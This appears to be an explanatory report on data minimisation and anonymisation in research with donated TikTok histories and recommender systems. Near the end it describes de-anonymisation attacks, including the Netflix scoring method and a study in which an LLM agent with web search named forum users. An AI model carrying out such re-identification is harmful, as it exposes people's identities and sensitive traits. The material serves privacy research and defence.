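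People's stated willingness to donate their data is a poor guide to whether they will do so. Keusch, Pankowska and colleagues (2024), in *Do you have two minutes to talk about your data?*, found that about 80% of more than 900 German Facebook users were willing to donate, but only about a third of those willing succeeded. Kmetty and Stefkovics (2025), in *Validating a willingness to share measure of a vignette experiment*, asked people about hypothetical donations and invited the same people to make a real one nine months later. The correlation between the two was moderate, at 0.28.

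Teams lose participants at several stages. *Studying Behavioral Addiction by Combining Surveys and Digital Traces* (2025) invited 1,590 people to donate TikTok data. Only 430 signed up, and 203 of them never came back, most likely because of privacy concerns. *How social media creators shape mass politics* (2025), a field experiment during the 2024 US elections, received TikTok files from 466 participants, but only 119 of the files contained a watch history. The researchers suggest that the other accounts may have been inactive or had restrictive privacy settings, or that the export may have been faulty.

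Asking for less data can reduce dropout. *How Much Data Should I Request?* (De León, Boeschoten and colleagues, 2026) randomly asked some participants for a year of Facebook and Instagram data and others for their entire history. Fewer of those asked for their entire history finished. The researchers attribute this mainly to the longer time platforms take to prepare larger files, not to greater worry about privacy. Persuasion also helps a little. *Can tailored recruitment messaging increase digital trace data donation compliance?* (De León, Votta and colleagues, 2026) sent people who had refused follow-up messages that addressed their reasons, and 5% of them then agreed.

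People who donate data also differ from people who do not. *How Representative Are Data Donations?* (Bruns, 2026) reports a talk by Ernesto de León on a study that invited about 4,600 members of a representative Dutch panel to donate data. The 500 who donated were older, better educated and less left-leaning, and had more digital skills and trust in science. Wedel and Ohme describe donors as typically younger, so the direction of the age bias can change between studies. In the Dutch study, most relationships between people's characteristics and their online behaviour were similar among donors and in the whole panel, though a few reversed direction.

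In the TikTok study, the average share of political videos could therefore be wrong for TikTok users as a whole, even if the study correctly finds that, say, older volunteers see more of them. To estimate the bias, the team needs some facts about the people who refused, such as their age group and education, so it should ask for these before inviting people to donate. It should also explain why it is asking and avoid keeping names with the answers.

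### The TikTok export, field by field

TikTok's list of exported fields includes blocked accounts and the recipient's address on shopping orders. Most of the fields are unrelated to the TikTok team's purpose.

| Field | Is it needed? | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| Video link | Yes, to find the video and label it | Keep the video's number |
| Date and time of each view | The date is needed, the hour is not | Coarsen to the date |
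| Watch duration | Not in the export, and not needed for a share of videos | Do not estimate it |
| Searches | Only to separate looked-up videos from recommended ones | Replace with a yes/no mark and drop the words |
| Likes, comments and shares | No | Drop |
| Direct messages | No, and they contain other people's words | Drop |
| IP addresses, device models and advertising identifiers | No | Drop |
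| Username, email address, phone number and date of birth | Age group only, if the team compares ages | Drop, and ask for age group in the survey |
| Advertising interests and activity on other sites | No | Drop |

The export has no field for watch duration, but researchers can often infer it. If someone opened one video at 20:14:05 and the next at 20:14:35, they spent at most 30 seconds on the first. *Counting How the Seconds Count* (2025) uses this method with 100 donated histories and compares the result with each video's length. The method overestimates watch time when someone puts the phone down, and it doesn't work for the last video of a session.

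The TikTok team doesn't need viewing durations to count what the feed showed, because a video that someone skipped after two seconds was still in the feed. It would need them if its stated purpose included the effect of earlier viewing. The program could then calculate the durations on the volunteer's device and send only a band, such as "under 5 seconds", with the date, so the university wouldn't learn, for example, that someone was awake at three in the morning.

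Similarly, the program can mark every video that someone opened within a few minutes of a search, then discard the search terms. The mark will sometimes be wrong, but the team can report its results with and without the marked videos. Some errors will remain whatever the team collects, because the export does not distinguish videos that TikTok recommended from videos that a friend sent. Karnam and colleagues found that it does not mark advertisements either.

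The same data field can be necessary for one study and excessive for another. Ur, Bryson and Jennings, in *Investigating Usage of TikTok for Information and Advice-Seeking*, ask participants for their search history as well as their watch history because they are studying how people use TikTok to find information.

Some teams also invite participants to add optional fields. Karnam and colleagues paid $5 for the required categories and $1 for each additional one. A participant's agreement to share an optional field does not make it necessary, so the controller still needs a reason to collect it. The EDPB's draft also requires controllers to check whether payments influence people's decision to consent.

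The period covered by the data needs a limit too. Donation studies have reported histories of very different lengths, and Wedel and Ohme found that TikTok typically provided only three months. The TikTok team should therefore test a few exports shortly before the study and ask volunteers to request their data soon after the election. Waiting could lose part of the two months before the vote, and it makes the videos harder to label because some will have disappeared from the platform. The team's program should discard everything outside those two months.

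The team could collect even less. Each device could first send its list of video numbers without the volunteer's code. The team would label all the videos and send the labels back, and each device would then calculate one percentage and return only that. The university would never hold an individual's history. However, volunteers would have to come back for a second step, and many would not. Other researchers could check the labels but could not rerun the analysis from the original records.

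### How many volunteers are necessary

Data minimisation applies to the number of people studied as well as the number of data fields collected. A team can justify its sample size by stating how precise the answer has to be.

Suppose the team wants to know what proportion of users had feeds in which at least 5% of videos were political. If the true proportion is p and the team asks n randomly chosen people, the standard error of its estimate is √(p(1−p)/n). About 95% of such estimates fall within 1.96 standard errors of the truth. If the team calls that margin d and solves for n, it gets:

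n = 1.96² p(1−p) / d²

The team doesn't know p in advance, so it uses 0.5, which gives the largest n. For a margin of 5 percentage points, d = 0.05 and n = 3.84 × 0.25 / 0.0025, or about 385 people. For a margin of 2 points, n is about 2,400. Because the margin is squared in the formula, halving it requires four times as many people.

The team's main result is an average, not a proportion of people, so it needs a slightly different formula. Each volunteer has their own percentage of political videos, and the formula uses the variance of those percentages in place of p(1−p). If the percentages have a standard deviation of 10 points, 385 volunteers are enough to estimate the average to within 1 point, and 97 are enough for 2 points. A team that needed only the less precise average would struggle to justify collecting 400 histories. A small pilot would show how much the percentages vary.

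Recruiting more people improves precision much more than collecting more videos per person. A volunteer who plays 100 videos a day has 6,000 in the two months. If the program picked 20 of the 60 days at random, it would send about 2,000. Where the true share is 5%, this would add an error of roughly half a point to that volunteer's percentage, or somewhat more if political videos bunch together on certain days. Because that error is small compared with the 10-point spread between people, the team could cut its 2.4 million rows to 800,000 and lose almost no precision. It would need consecutive days only if it also wanted to study how earlier viewing affects later recommendations.

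#### Subgroups

The formula applies separately to each group the team wants to describe. For a margin of 5 points in each of four age groups, the team needs about 385 people per group, or 1,540 in total. Comparing groups takes even more people, because both estimates contain error. To estimate the difference between two groups' proportions to within 5 points, the team needs about 770 people in each group. With 400 volunteers split evenly between two groups, the margin on the difference is almost 10 points.

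The team should therefore choose its comparisons before it recruits. Adding subgroups in case they are interesting either requires many more histories or produces estimates too uncertain to use.

#### Studies that are too small

A sample can also be too small to justify collecting the data. If the team expects younger and older users to differ by 5 points, 200 histories from each group will probably not be enough to show whether they do. The university would then have exposed 400 people to the risks of processing records of their political interests without answering its question. Radboud's guidance limits collection to what is required to "successfully answer" the question, which rules out studies that are too small to do so as well as those that collect too much.

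The team can recruit more people, accept a wider margin or drop the comparison. It shouldn't keep adding volunteers after it reaches its target just because they are available. A small pilot is still defensible, because its purpose is to test the procedure or estimate the variance. Small studies can also contribute to a later combined analysis, but only if the consent and the storage plan allow it.

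Recruitment also uses personal data. At Wedel and Ohme's rate of 5.8%, the TikTok team would have to approach about 6,900 users to get 400 histories, and about 41,000 to get 2,400. The team would handle contact details and perhaps survey answers from all of them. These formulas also assume random sampling. A larger sample of volunteers makes the estimate more precise, but it does not remove the bias that arises when certain kinds of people refuse.

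### What a watch history reveals

Besides political opinions, Article 9 covers health, sexual orientation, religion and several other matters. A watch history may reveal these even if it has no labelled field for them. Someone who repeatedly watches videos about insulin pumps may have diabetes, and someone who watches coming-out stories may be gay. Either could instead be a relative, a teacher or just curious.

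The Court of Justice has interpreted Article 9 broadly. In a 2022 case about Lithuanian officials' declarations of interests, it held that Article 9 protects data that indirectly reveal sexual orientation. In *Meta Platforms v Bundeskartellamt* (2023), it held that records of visits to websites or apps can be protected if they reveal sensitive information. It added that when a controller collects sensitive and ordinary data together and cannot separate them, Article 9's prohibition covers the whole set unless an exception applies. A team that collects complete watch histories should therefore assume that Article 9 covers all of them.

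Besides explicit consent, the EDPB's draft discusses the exception for data that people have "manifestly made public", for example on social media. This may cover a user who posts a video campaigning for a party, but it won't cover viewers, because watching a video in a private feed does not make anything public.

Consent works best when people can see what they are agreeing to, and a watch history is very hard to inspect. *The Challenges of Working with TikTok Data Donations* (Bruns, 2026) reports a talk by Felicia Loecherbach on donations from about 100 Dutch adolescents, which contained 23 million activities. The exports included links and times but no titles, so participants could hardly check them for videos they would prefer to keep private.

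Wedel and Ohme's study suggests that people do not check what they donate. In the first round, 40 of 297 donors across four platforms deleted something. TikTok donors removed searches, comments and the names of accounts they followed, but nobody removed anything from the watch history. Wedel and Ohme think this is because links and times look harmless. Donors who deleted entries tended to be younger, and on TikTok they removed between 43% and 50% of the affected records on average, so deletions can bias the results as well as shrink the data. For *Meaningful informed consent?* (2025), Groot Kormelink, Houwing and colleagues asked twenty people to think aloud as they donated. Participants valued being able to delete data, even when they did not know what to look for or overlooked the feature.

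Reviewing therefore protects volunteers mainly against fields that the TikTok team should have dropped anyway. The watch history needs other protection. The team can say plainly on the consent form that the links may reveal someone's politics, health or sexuality, and let volunteers exclude whole days. Once it has labelled the videos, it can replace every non-political one with "other" in its analysis file. That file would no longer show whether someone watched videos about diabetes, but it would still show their interest in politics because the study measures it.

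### Other people in the feed

A volunteer can consent for themselves but not for the people in their feed. A TikTok video has a creator and may also include bystanders and named commenters. The team needs a legal basis other than consent to process these people's data, and it must inform them unless one of the exceptions in Article 14 applies. The team can reduce the problem by storing only the video's ID number and label and by not collecting comments.

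In a study of WhatsApp group chats, the program Port lists the names in the chat and asks the participant to select their own. It can then discard everyone else's messages, or replace the other names with labels and count only how often people reply to each other. The filtering happens on the participant's device, so the researchers never receive the other names.

#### The AlgorithmWatch case

In 2021, Facebook, which owned Instagram, objected to a study of the platform partly on the grounds that it collected data about people who had not agreed to take part. AlgorithmWatch, a Berlin non-profit that investigates algorithms, had launched the project in March 2020. Over 14 months, about 1,500 volunteers took part by installing a browser extension that copied the posts in their Instagram feeds to a database. AlgorithmWatch concluded that Instagram probably favoured pictures that showed bodies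 in particular ways, and that politicians reached more people if their posts contained no text. Facebook denied both claims and called the research flawed.

In early May 2021, Facebook asked for a meeting. According to AlgorithmWatch, the company said that the extension broke its terms of service, which prohibited automated data collection, and that it would move to "more formal engagement" unless AlgorithmWatch resolved the issue. It also argued that the project violated the GDPR, because the feeds contained pictures from users who had not agreed to take part.

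AlgorithmWatch answered that the volunteers were only accessing their own feeds and sharing them for research. It said its server deleted other users' data on arrival, and that anyone could verify this in the published source code. It regarded Facebook's message as a veiled threat to sue and decided it could not risk a court case against such a large company, so it ended the project on 13 July 2021.

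Facebook disputed this account. A spokesperson told the Daily Caller News Foundation, a US news organisation, that the company had not threatened to sue. Facebook said it had contacted AlgorithmWatch repeatedly to find a way for the project to continue without violating users' privacy.

The data-protection argument had some merit. Receiving someone's picture and deleting it a moment later are both processing under the GDPR, so the project needed a legal basis for the other users' data. Filtering inside the extension would also have minimised data better than filtering on the server. But the GDPR does not require consent from everyone in a dataset. AlgorithmWatch could have argued that it had a legitimate interest in examining a powerful platform, that it could not observe feeds without briefly receiving the posts in them, and that immediate deletion kept the effect on other users small. That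 argument looks fairly strong, but no court or regulator ruled on it.

A study can comply with the GDPR and still break Facebook's terms of service, which are a contract between the company and its users. Facebook has also used privacy arguments against research. In August 2021 it closed the accounts of researchers at New York University's Ad Observatory, whose browser extension collected advertisements, and cited an order by the Federal Trade Commission, the US consumer protection agency. The Commission called this claim "inaccurate".

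AlgorithmWatch deleted its data when it closed the project, before the DSA's route for requesting data from platforms was available. Its media partners kept only anonymised versions.

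## How much behavioural data a recommender needs: the experiments

The TikTok team can justify its sample size with a formula because it wants to estimate one percentage to a stated precision. A company that runs a recommender, however, can always argue that it needs more data, because every extra click might make the next suggestion slightly better. Computer scientists have tested this argument by removing part of people's records, running the recommender again and measuring how much worse its suggestions become.

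In an early experiment for a master's thesis at Delft University of Technology, *Comparative Analysis of Techniques for Data Minimization for Recommender System algorithms*, Krishnaraj (2019) shortened the profiles of film raters. Among users with long profiles, 60% could have theirs cut to 20 ratings with minimal effect on accuracy. The thesis showed that much of the data added little, but it did not establish how a controller should decide what is necessary.

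### Turning "necessary" into a condition

The Article 29 Working Party, the EDPB's predecessor, considered "improving user experience" generally too vague to count as a specified purpose. In *Operationalizing the Legal Principle of Data Minimization for Personalization* (2020), Biega, Potash and colleagues proposed replacing such phrases with a measure of recommendation quality. The controller chooses the measure, decides how much quality it is willing to lose, and looks for the smallest amount of data that keeps the loss within that limit.

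Let R_u be all the ratings that user u has given and S_u the ones the system may use. Let q(S_u) be the quality of u's recommendations when the system uses only S_u, and λ the largest acceptable loss. Under global data minimisation, the controller finds the smallest k such that every user supplies k ratings and

mean over all users of [q(R_u) − q(S_u)] ≤ λ

Under per-user data minimisation, it finds the smallest k such that every user supplies k ratings and

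q(R_u) − q(S_u) ≤ λ for every user u

Suppose a hypothetical service has 100 users, measures quality from 0 to 1 and sets λ at 0.02. With ten ratings each, 95 users lose no quality and five lose 0.20. The average loss is 0.01, so the service meets the global condition but fails the per-user condition. Because k, the number of ratings per user, is the same for everyone, the service would have to collect more data from all 100 users to reduce the loss for those five.

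### Withholding most of a user's ratings

Biega and colleagues tested both definitions on film ratings from MovieLens, a recommendation site run for research, and on Google ratings of businesses. They kept only people with at least 45 ratings, which left about 2,500 film raters and 2,200 business raters. The system had all the ratings from 70% of these users. For each of the others, the researchers set aside some ratings as a test and gave the system 1, 3, 7, 15 or at most 100 of the rest.

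The experiments used two standard algorithms. The k-nearest-neighbours method (kNN) predicts a user's rating of an item from the ratings given by the 30 most similar users who rated it. Matrix factorisation (SVD) learns 30 numbers for each user and each item and combines them to predict ratings.

The table shows the prediction error when the researchers kept a random selection of the film ratings. The error is the root mean squared error, roughly the typical gap between predicted and actual ratings on a scale from 0.5 to 5.

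| Ratings used per user | Share withheld | Error, kNN | Error, SVD |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 99% | 1.062 | 0.876 |
| 3 | 96% | 1.051 | 0.861 |
| 7 | 90% | 1.013 | 0.843 |
| 15 | 79% | 0.963 | 0.828 |
| All | 0% | 0.915 | 0.818 |

Withholding 90% of a user's ratings raised SVD's error by only 0.025. SVD's score for ranking each user's favourite films near the top barely changed, even with a single rating. kNN was more sensitive to missing ratings, probably because it has to find similar users from the few films they have in common.

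The researchers also tried six other ways of choosing ratings: the most recent, the user's favourites, the user's least favourites, the most-rated films, the films most characteristic of the whole dataset, and the films on which opinions varied most. For kNN, keeping the most-rated films worked better than random choice, with an error of 0.935 at 15 ratings. Keeping favourites also helped kNN, but SVD made worse predictions from 15 favourites than from one.

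These losses may be small partly because even a crude guess is rarely far off. Most people avoid extreme ratings, and three of the ten possible values made up 61% of the ratings in the system's data. The losses grew when Biega and colleagues removed the parts of SVD that record how generous each user is and how well liked each film is, so some of the apparent robustness probably came from knowing which films people in general like. The model also had the full ratings of 70% of users throughout, so the experiment shows that one person can give much less data if many others give everything, but not what would happen if everybody gave less.

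#### Who loses most

When the researchers withheld data, some people received much worse recommendations than before, but this was not visible in the average. The overall spread of errors also stayed about the same, although individuals' positions within it changed.

It was hard to predict whose recommendations would get worse. Losses varied most among people with few ratings and people whose tastes resembled few others'. But six characteristics, including the number of ratings and the variety of genres, together explained at most about 10% of the variation in losses for kNN. For SVD they explained up to 40%, but only when the system kept people's favourite or least favourite films. People who rated harshly did badly when the system kept their favourites, probably because their top scores looked mediocre next to other people's.

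Users with lower error on their full data, meaning those the system served better, tended to lose more when their data was reduced. This runs against the paper's suggestion that people the system already served badly would be harmed most. The paper also warns that minorities may suffer, because a system can serve the majority from a few ratings each but needs more from people unlike them. This is plausible, but the experiment did not compare demographic groups.

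### Cutting each history to its own length

A uniform k fits the legal idea of necessity badly if some people's tastes are harder to predict than others'. Leysen, Favier and Goethals (2025), in *What Data is Really Necessary?*, let the number vary. If H is a user's full history, they look for

the smallest I ⊆ H such that quality(I) / quality(H) ≥ η

Here η is the share of the original quality that each user must keep. At η = 0.98, for example, no user may lose more than 2% of their original quality.

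The study concerns inference data, the records a finished model uses to recommend items to a particular person, and not training data. The researchers used data from Netflix, MovieLens and the Million Song Dataset, reducing each record to whether a person had liked a film or played a song. They tested two models that work from similarities between items. ItemKNN is an established baseline, and EASE is a simple model that is among the most accurate on several of these datasets.

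The researchers could not check every possible subset of a long history, so they compared shortcuts. Some use a simple rule, such as keeping the most popular items. Greedy forward selection starts with nothing and repeatedly adds the record that improves quality most. The study's own method, greedy removal, starts with the full history and repeatedly deletes the record that matters least, until any further deletion would break the condition. The table gives the share of records left by the best of the greedy methods.

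| Model | Dataset | Kept at η = 1.00 | Kept at η = 0.98 |
|---|---|---|---|
| EASE | Netflix | 98.5% | 49.3% |
| EASE | MovieLens | 98.7% | 60.8% |
| EASE | Million Song | 97.8% | 67.3% |
| ItemKNN | Netflix | 92.5% | 27.0% |
| ItemKNN | MovieLens | 99.9% | 15.5% |
| ItemKNN | Million Song | 88.2% | 49.1% |

Almost all the data are necessary if the recommendations must be as good as before, but between a third and five-sixths are unnecessary if they may be 2% worse. On MovieLens, a company using EASE could justify keeping about four times as much data as one using ItemKNN. Greedy removal did best under strict targets, but forward selection often did better with ItemKNN under looser ones.

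People with long histories could have a larger share of their records removed. At η = 0.99 on Netflix with EASE, greedy removal left 78% of the records of people with fewer than 88 films, and 46% for people with 352 to 440. The second group still needed more films, roughly 160 to 200 each. Results also differed widely among people with equally long histories, which Leysen and colleagues attribute to some tastes being more complex than others.

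For individual users, the method judges quality against the model's own recommendations from the full history, because a handful of withheld films gives little evidence about one person. Tests on withheld films gave results close to the target on average, but this standard still favours whatever the model already did. A more important limit for the law is that the software has to examine the complete history to find out which parts are unnecessary. The method can therefore reduce what a platform keeps and uses afterwards, but not what it collects. For the longest Netflix histories, greedy removal also ran the model about 60,000 times per person.

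### Deciding when to stop collecting

To limit collection itself, a controller must predict the value of data it does not yet have. The system that Shanmugam, Shabanian and colleagues (2021), in *Learning to Limit Data Collection via Scaling Laws*, built for this purpose is called FIDO, short for Framework for Inhibiting Data Overcollection. It works in a loop:

1. Collect a small batch of ratings.
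2. Train the recommender on samples of different sizes from the data so far, measure the error of each version, and fit a curve of error against the amount of data.
3. Calculate the slope of the curve at the current amount. If one more rating would reduce the error by less than a chosen threshold t, stop. Otherwise, collect another batch.

An invented curve shows how the rule works. Suppose a recommender's error after n ratings per user is

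error = 0.80 + 0.5n^(−0.5)

The gain from one more rating is the slope with its sign reversed, 0.25n^(−1.5). If the controller sets t at 0.0001, it stops when n^(1.5) = 2,500, at about n = 184. The error is then 0.837, and no amount of further data could bring it below 0.80. With a threshold ten times smaller, the controller would stop at about 855 ratings, collecting more than four times as much data to reduce the error by 0.02, to 0.817.

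In real learning curves, performance is poor with very little data, then improves steadily, then flattens out. FIDO therefore joins three curves of the form a·n^(−b), one for each phase. A single curve fitted mostly to the middle phase predicts that the steady improvement will continue, so the controller collects too much data.

Shanmugam and colleagues tested this on MovieLens and Google ratings with an SVD recommender. On the larger Google dataset, with a mid-range threshold, FIDO stopped after collecting about 42% of the available ratings, almost exactly where a rule with access to every measurement would have stopped. A method that fitted a single curve stopped at about 61%. Predictions were less reliable on the smaller datasets.

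The stopping point depends heavily on the threshold. In one set of tests on the same Google data, the correct stopping point was 21% of the ratings at one threshold and 96% at a threshold five times smaller. The GDPR does not specify which threshold is right. Shanmugam and colleagues argue only that collection is hard to justify as necessary once the curve has flattened, and suggest asking users how much quality matters to them.

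Shanmugam and colleagues also found a conflict between collecting less data in total and treating users equally. Some systems reduce collection by requesting the ratings they predict with the least certainty. These systems reached the same point with fewer ratings, but took a large share of them from a small number of users. Partly for this reason, Shanmugam and colleagues recommend choosing ratings at random instead. More data made recommendations worse for about 20% of users, so a single curve for all users does not describe what each person gains.

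### Other ways to define the minimum

Personalised language models, which adapt their answers to a user, raise the same question of how many past records a system should consult. In *Less Is Personal*, Liu, Qiu and colleagues (2026) trained a small controller that adds a user's records to the model's prompt one at a time and decides when to stop, sometimes before adding any. It is designed to find the smallest set of records that is nearly as useful as the best available set. On six tasks it beat eight other methods of choosing records.

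One test used in training the controller could be useful in data protection. Liu and colleagues replaced a user's record with a similar one from someone else and checked whether the answer got worse. If it did not, the record had helped as a general example rather than as information about that user, which makes it hard to call the user's own data necessary. However, the aim was to shorten prompts, and the controller selects from a history the service already holds.

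The experiments discussed so far mostly measure the number of records, but a smaller dataset is not always safer. In *The Data Minimization Principle in Machine Learning*, Ganesh, Shokri and colleagues (2024) cut a bank's marketing data to 18.75% of its entries while losing 2% of accuracy. They then tried to recover the deleted entries and match records to people. An attacker could often infer what was missing because facts about a person are related, and the protection fell short of what the regulations seem to require. Biega and colleagues also found that even when each MovieLens user supplied only three ratings, about two were enough on average to single that user out.

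Some researchers therefore measure the risk to people alongside the usefulness of the data. *Algorithmic Data Minimization for Machine Learning over Internet-of-Things Data Streams* (2025) describes minimisation as a game in which one player tries to complete a task with sensor data and the other tries to identify the people in it. *Only Whats Necessary* (2026) takes a similar approach to software that detects unusual events in video, and lets the controller choose between settings that trade accuracy against leaked personal information. Neither paper concerns recommenders. *SoK* (2025), a survey of the field, adds that a low average risk of reconstruction does not guarantee that every individual is protected.

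### What can be measured, and what the law leaves open

In their legal analysis, Finck and Biega explain why these experiments do not amount to a legal test. A controller that ties its purpose to performance still has to choose a measure, decide how to obtain the measure's values, and decide whether to average over all users or check each one. Different choices can give different answers, and measures such as clicks are only substitutes for what the controller cares about, such as satisfaction.

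Performance-based definitions of data minimisation also create awkward incentives. A company is allowed to collect more data if its algorithm needs more, so it could choose a model that needs a lot of data in order to collect it. A company that predicts the value of new data badly could also end up with permission to collect more of it. Regulators would struggle to detect either problem. A controller might show that every item in a large dataset contributes something, even though a different and much smaller dataset would have worked as well.

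It is even debatable whether the service needs personal data at all. A film site can recommend the films that are selling the most cinema tickets. Finck and Biega conclude that platforms collect behavioural data to improve recommendations, which would be possible without it. But they also think that a video service could probably satisfy purpose limitation by stating that it processes data to "provide personalized video recommendations". The question then becomes how good the recommendations have to be, which the GDPR doesn't specify.

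Finck and Biega found little guidance in 2021 on how much data is necessary. The British and Norwegian regulators had suggested looking at curves of performance against the amount of data, but had not explained how to choose the performance measure or the threshold. One study had found that software developers minimised data inconsistently. Finck and Biega wanted the EDPB to issue more concrete guidance and computer scientists to propose methods that lawyers could assess. They doubted that compliance could be fully automated, because what is necessary depends on context. Leysen and colleagues later found that the amount of necessary data changed with almost every technical choice, which supports that doubt.

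#### The conflict with fairness

Article 5 also requires processing to be fair, and it does not rank fairness above or below data minimisation. The two can conflict. A service that collects the same small amount of data from everyone may give worse recommendations to people with unusual tastes, but if it collects more from them to make the recommendations equally good, they give up more privacy than others for the same result.

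Finck and Biega point to the requirement in Article 5(1)(c) that personal data be "adequate". If a dataset contains too few people from some group for the system to work properly for them, the data are inadequate, and the article can require collecting more. They leave the balance to be decided case by case.

Per-user minimisation would prevent some of the harm, but the version that Leysen and colleagues tested compares each person only with their own starting point. The condition is still met if someone whose recommendations were already poor keeps 98% of that quality. A controller that cares about equal treatment would also need to compare recommendation quality between people.

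### Why an audit may need what a platform can discard

Researchers who build recommenders can apply these methods to their own data. A team with 500 logged ratings per person can test whether 50 would be enough, and should explain why if it keeps the rest. Researchers should be careful about relying on the published percentages, though, because all four recommender studies used fairly simple models with ratings of films or businesses, or records of songs played. None tested the large neural networks or second-by-second viewing data used in modern video feeds.

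The TikTok team is measuring a recommender, not trying to make accurate recommendations. It can keep the form of the definitions but replace recommendation quality with the share of political videos, looking for the smallest part of each history that gives nearly the same share. The earlier calculation that 20 randomly chosen days could replace 60 was a test of this kind.

That reduction works for an average but can fail for rare events. Suppose the team also wanted to know how many volunteers were shown videos giving a false election date. As an invented case, say that 8 of the 400 volunteers received three such videos each, on three different days out of 60. If the team keeps 20 random days, the chance that it misses all three for a given volunteer is

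(40 × 39 × 38) / (60 × 59 × 58) ≈ 0.29

The team would therefore miss two or three of the eight people on average, though its estimate of the political share would hardly change. Choosing records by popularity, which worked well for kNN, would probably be worse, because the videos in question may have reached few people.

A pilot with complete histories would not reliably reveal the problem either. If 2% of users are affected, a pilot of 30 people has about a 55% chance of including none of them. In that case, the team would wrongly conclude that 20 days were enough.

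Preparing the datasets can also remove data that an auditor needs. Biega and colleagues left out people with fewer than 45 ratings, and Leysen and colleagues counted only high film ratings as positive records. Both choices are reasonable for predicting what people will enjoy, but an auditor may be interested in people who rarely use the service, or in videos that people were shown and disliked.

Deleting personal characteristics can also make unequal treatment harder to detect. A platform may delete users' ages after finding that they add nothing to accuracy because viewing habits already reveal them. But an auditor needs users' age groups to check whether older users receive more false election claims. Finck and Biega cite research on audits in which removing sensitive attributes such as gender made it harder to check whether a system was fair. If the attribute falls under Article 9, as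 ethnicity does, the auditor also needs one of that article's exceptions.

Data minimisation does not prohibit such an audit, because records that TikTok doesn't need for its recommendations can be necessary for a study of its mistakes. But the team has to name the rare event or group comparison in its stated purpose before it collects the data. "Detecting false claims about voting in volunteers' feeds" could justify collecting all 60 days of history, but the chance of finding something interesting could not. Even then, the team can search the histories on volunteers' devices, comparing each one with a list of known false videos and sending back only the matches.

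## Why behavioural records are hard to anonymise

After cutting its data to what the question needs, a team must still decide in what form to hold them. Under Article 89(1) and the EDPB's draft research guidelines, anonymised data are the first choice, pseudonymised data the second, and directly identifying data a last resort. Researchers should make this choice when they draft the research plan and keep checking that the method still protects people, especially if they combine datasets.

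The TikTok team can publish anonymised results, such as an average share of political videos, but it needs more detailed data for its own analysis. The EDPB cites research that follows individuals over time as an example of work that needs pseudonymised data, because researchers need an identifier, such as the TikTok team's codes, to connect one day's records with the next. The connected records also form a long account of one person's behaviour, and such accounts are rarely alike.

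### The attack on the Netflix Prize data

In October 2006 Netflix, then a DVD rental service, offered $1 million for a better recommendation system. To help contestants, it published about 100 million film ratings by 480,189 subscribers, roughly one in eight of its customers. It removed their names and left only ratings and dates. Netflix told subscribers that they probably couldn't reliably find their own ratings in the data, even if they knew all of them.

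Narayanan and Shmatikov (2008), in *Robust De-anonymization of Large Datasets*, showed that this was wrong. Their attacker knows a few films that the target has rated, roughly what the target thought of them and roughly when. A conversation with a colleague could reveal this much. The attacker then looks for the target's complete record in three steps:

1. Score every record in the dataset by how well it agrees with what the attacker knows.
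2. Compare the best score with the second best.
3. Accept the best record if it leads by more than 1.5 standard deviations of all the scores. Otherwise, conclude that there is no match.

With the gaps taken as absolute values, the score of a record is

score = Σ (1 / log nᵢ) × (e^(−rating gap / 1.5) + e^(−gap in days / 30))

The sum covers the films the attacker knows about, and nᵢ is the number of subscribers who rated film i. Films with fewer ratings count for more. A film with 100 ratings has 2.5 times the weight of one with 100,000, since log 100,000 is 2.5 times log 100. Before weighting, a record with the right rating and a date 14 days off scores 1.63 for that film, while a record with a rating one star off and a date 300 days off scores 0.51. Because the total is a sum over films, one wrong fact lowers it only a little.

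| What the attacker knows | Error in dates | Subscribers uniquely identified |
|---|---|---|
| 2 ratings | Up to 3 days | 68% |
| 8 ratings, of which 2 may be wrong | Up to 14 days | 99% |
| 8 ratings of films outside the 500 most-rated, of which 2 may be wrong | No dates known | 84% |

The attack worked because most subscribers' lists of films were not even moderately similar to anyone else's in the dataset. Small random changes to the ratings would have done little to stop it, and large ones would have made the data useless for building recommenders.

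These percentages come from simulations that drew the attacker's knowledge from the records themselves and added errors. Narayanan and Shmatikov also tried the attack with outside information from IMDb, a public website where people rate films, often under their own names. They tested a few dozen IMDb users and found strong matches for two. One man's Netflix ratings pointed to political and religious views that his IMDb ratings did not reveal. This shows that the attack can work in practice, but the sample is too small to estimate how many subscribers were at risk.

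### Browsing histories and attacks with language models

Web browsing is similarly distinctive. *Browsing behavior exposes identities on the Web* (Oliveira, Yang and colleagues, 2025) analysed the browsing of 2,148 people in Germany in October 2018. For 95% of them, nobody else in the sample had the same four most-visited websites. Even when the researchers kept only visits to the 100 most popular sites, a person's top five still distinguished 82% of users.

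An attacker can identify someone from a unique record only by matching it with something else. Oliveira and colleagues tested such matching by splitting ten hours of each person's browsing in half. The ten most-visited sites were the same in both halves for 80% of people, but the halves were adjacent in time, so the result is weak evidence about whether records months apart can be matched.

Re-identification depends heavily on how much an attacker can observe. *Replication* (Bird, Segall and Lopatka, 2020) used two weeks of browsing data from about 52,000 Firefox users. Help Net Security's *Confirmed* reports the results for a pool of 1,766 people. With data on 100 websites, over 90% of profiles were unique, but the researchers could re-identify fewer than 10% of people. With data on 10,000 websites, they could re-identify about 80%.

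Having more users in a dataset, or more time between records, gives people limited protection against re-identification. *Rethinking Fingerprinting* (Crichton, Cranor and Christin, 2025) followed over 150,000 users for two years and found that browsing habits changed slowly, over months to years. It also found that when tracking is interrupted, for example because a user deletes their cookies, an observer who sees one browsing session before the break and one after it could remove 84% to 95% of that user's anonymity.

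The Netflix attack needed a structured list of films and dates. Language models can extract such lists from ordinary text, which makes much more outside information usable. *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs* (Lermen, Swanson and colleagues, 2026) describes a test on 338 users of the technology forum Hacker News who had linked to their LinkedIn profiles. The researchers removed names and links from summaries of these users' posts and gave the summaries to an AI agent that could search the web. It named 226 people correctly and 25 incorrectly, at a cost of $1 to $4 each. People who publish a link to their real identity are probably easier to identify than most.

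Another experiment by Lermen and colleagues used data closer to a watch history. They took 9,781 Reddit users who discussed films in both a general forum and smaller ones, and treated each person's posts in the two places as separate accounts. They then used language models to try to match the accounts using only the opinions about films. At a setting where 90% of the attack's matches were correct, it correctly matched 3.1% of the people who had mentioned one film in both places and 48.1% of those who had mentioned ten or more.

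These rates are far below the 99% in the Netflix simulation, probably because what people write in one place rarely matches their records elsewhere so closely. Under a stricter requirement that 99% of matches be correct, the models found 2.8% of users and an adapted version of the Netflix method found none. Language models have therefore made it possible to match people from casual remarks, but success still depends on how much the two sources overlap.

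### The TikTok histories with codes instead of names

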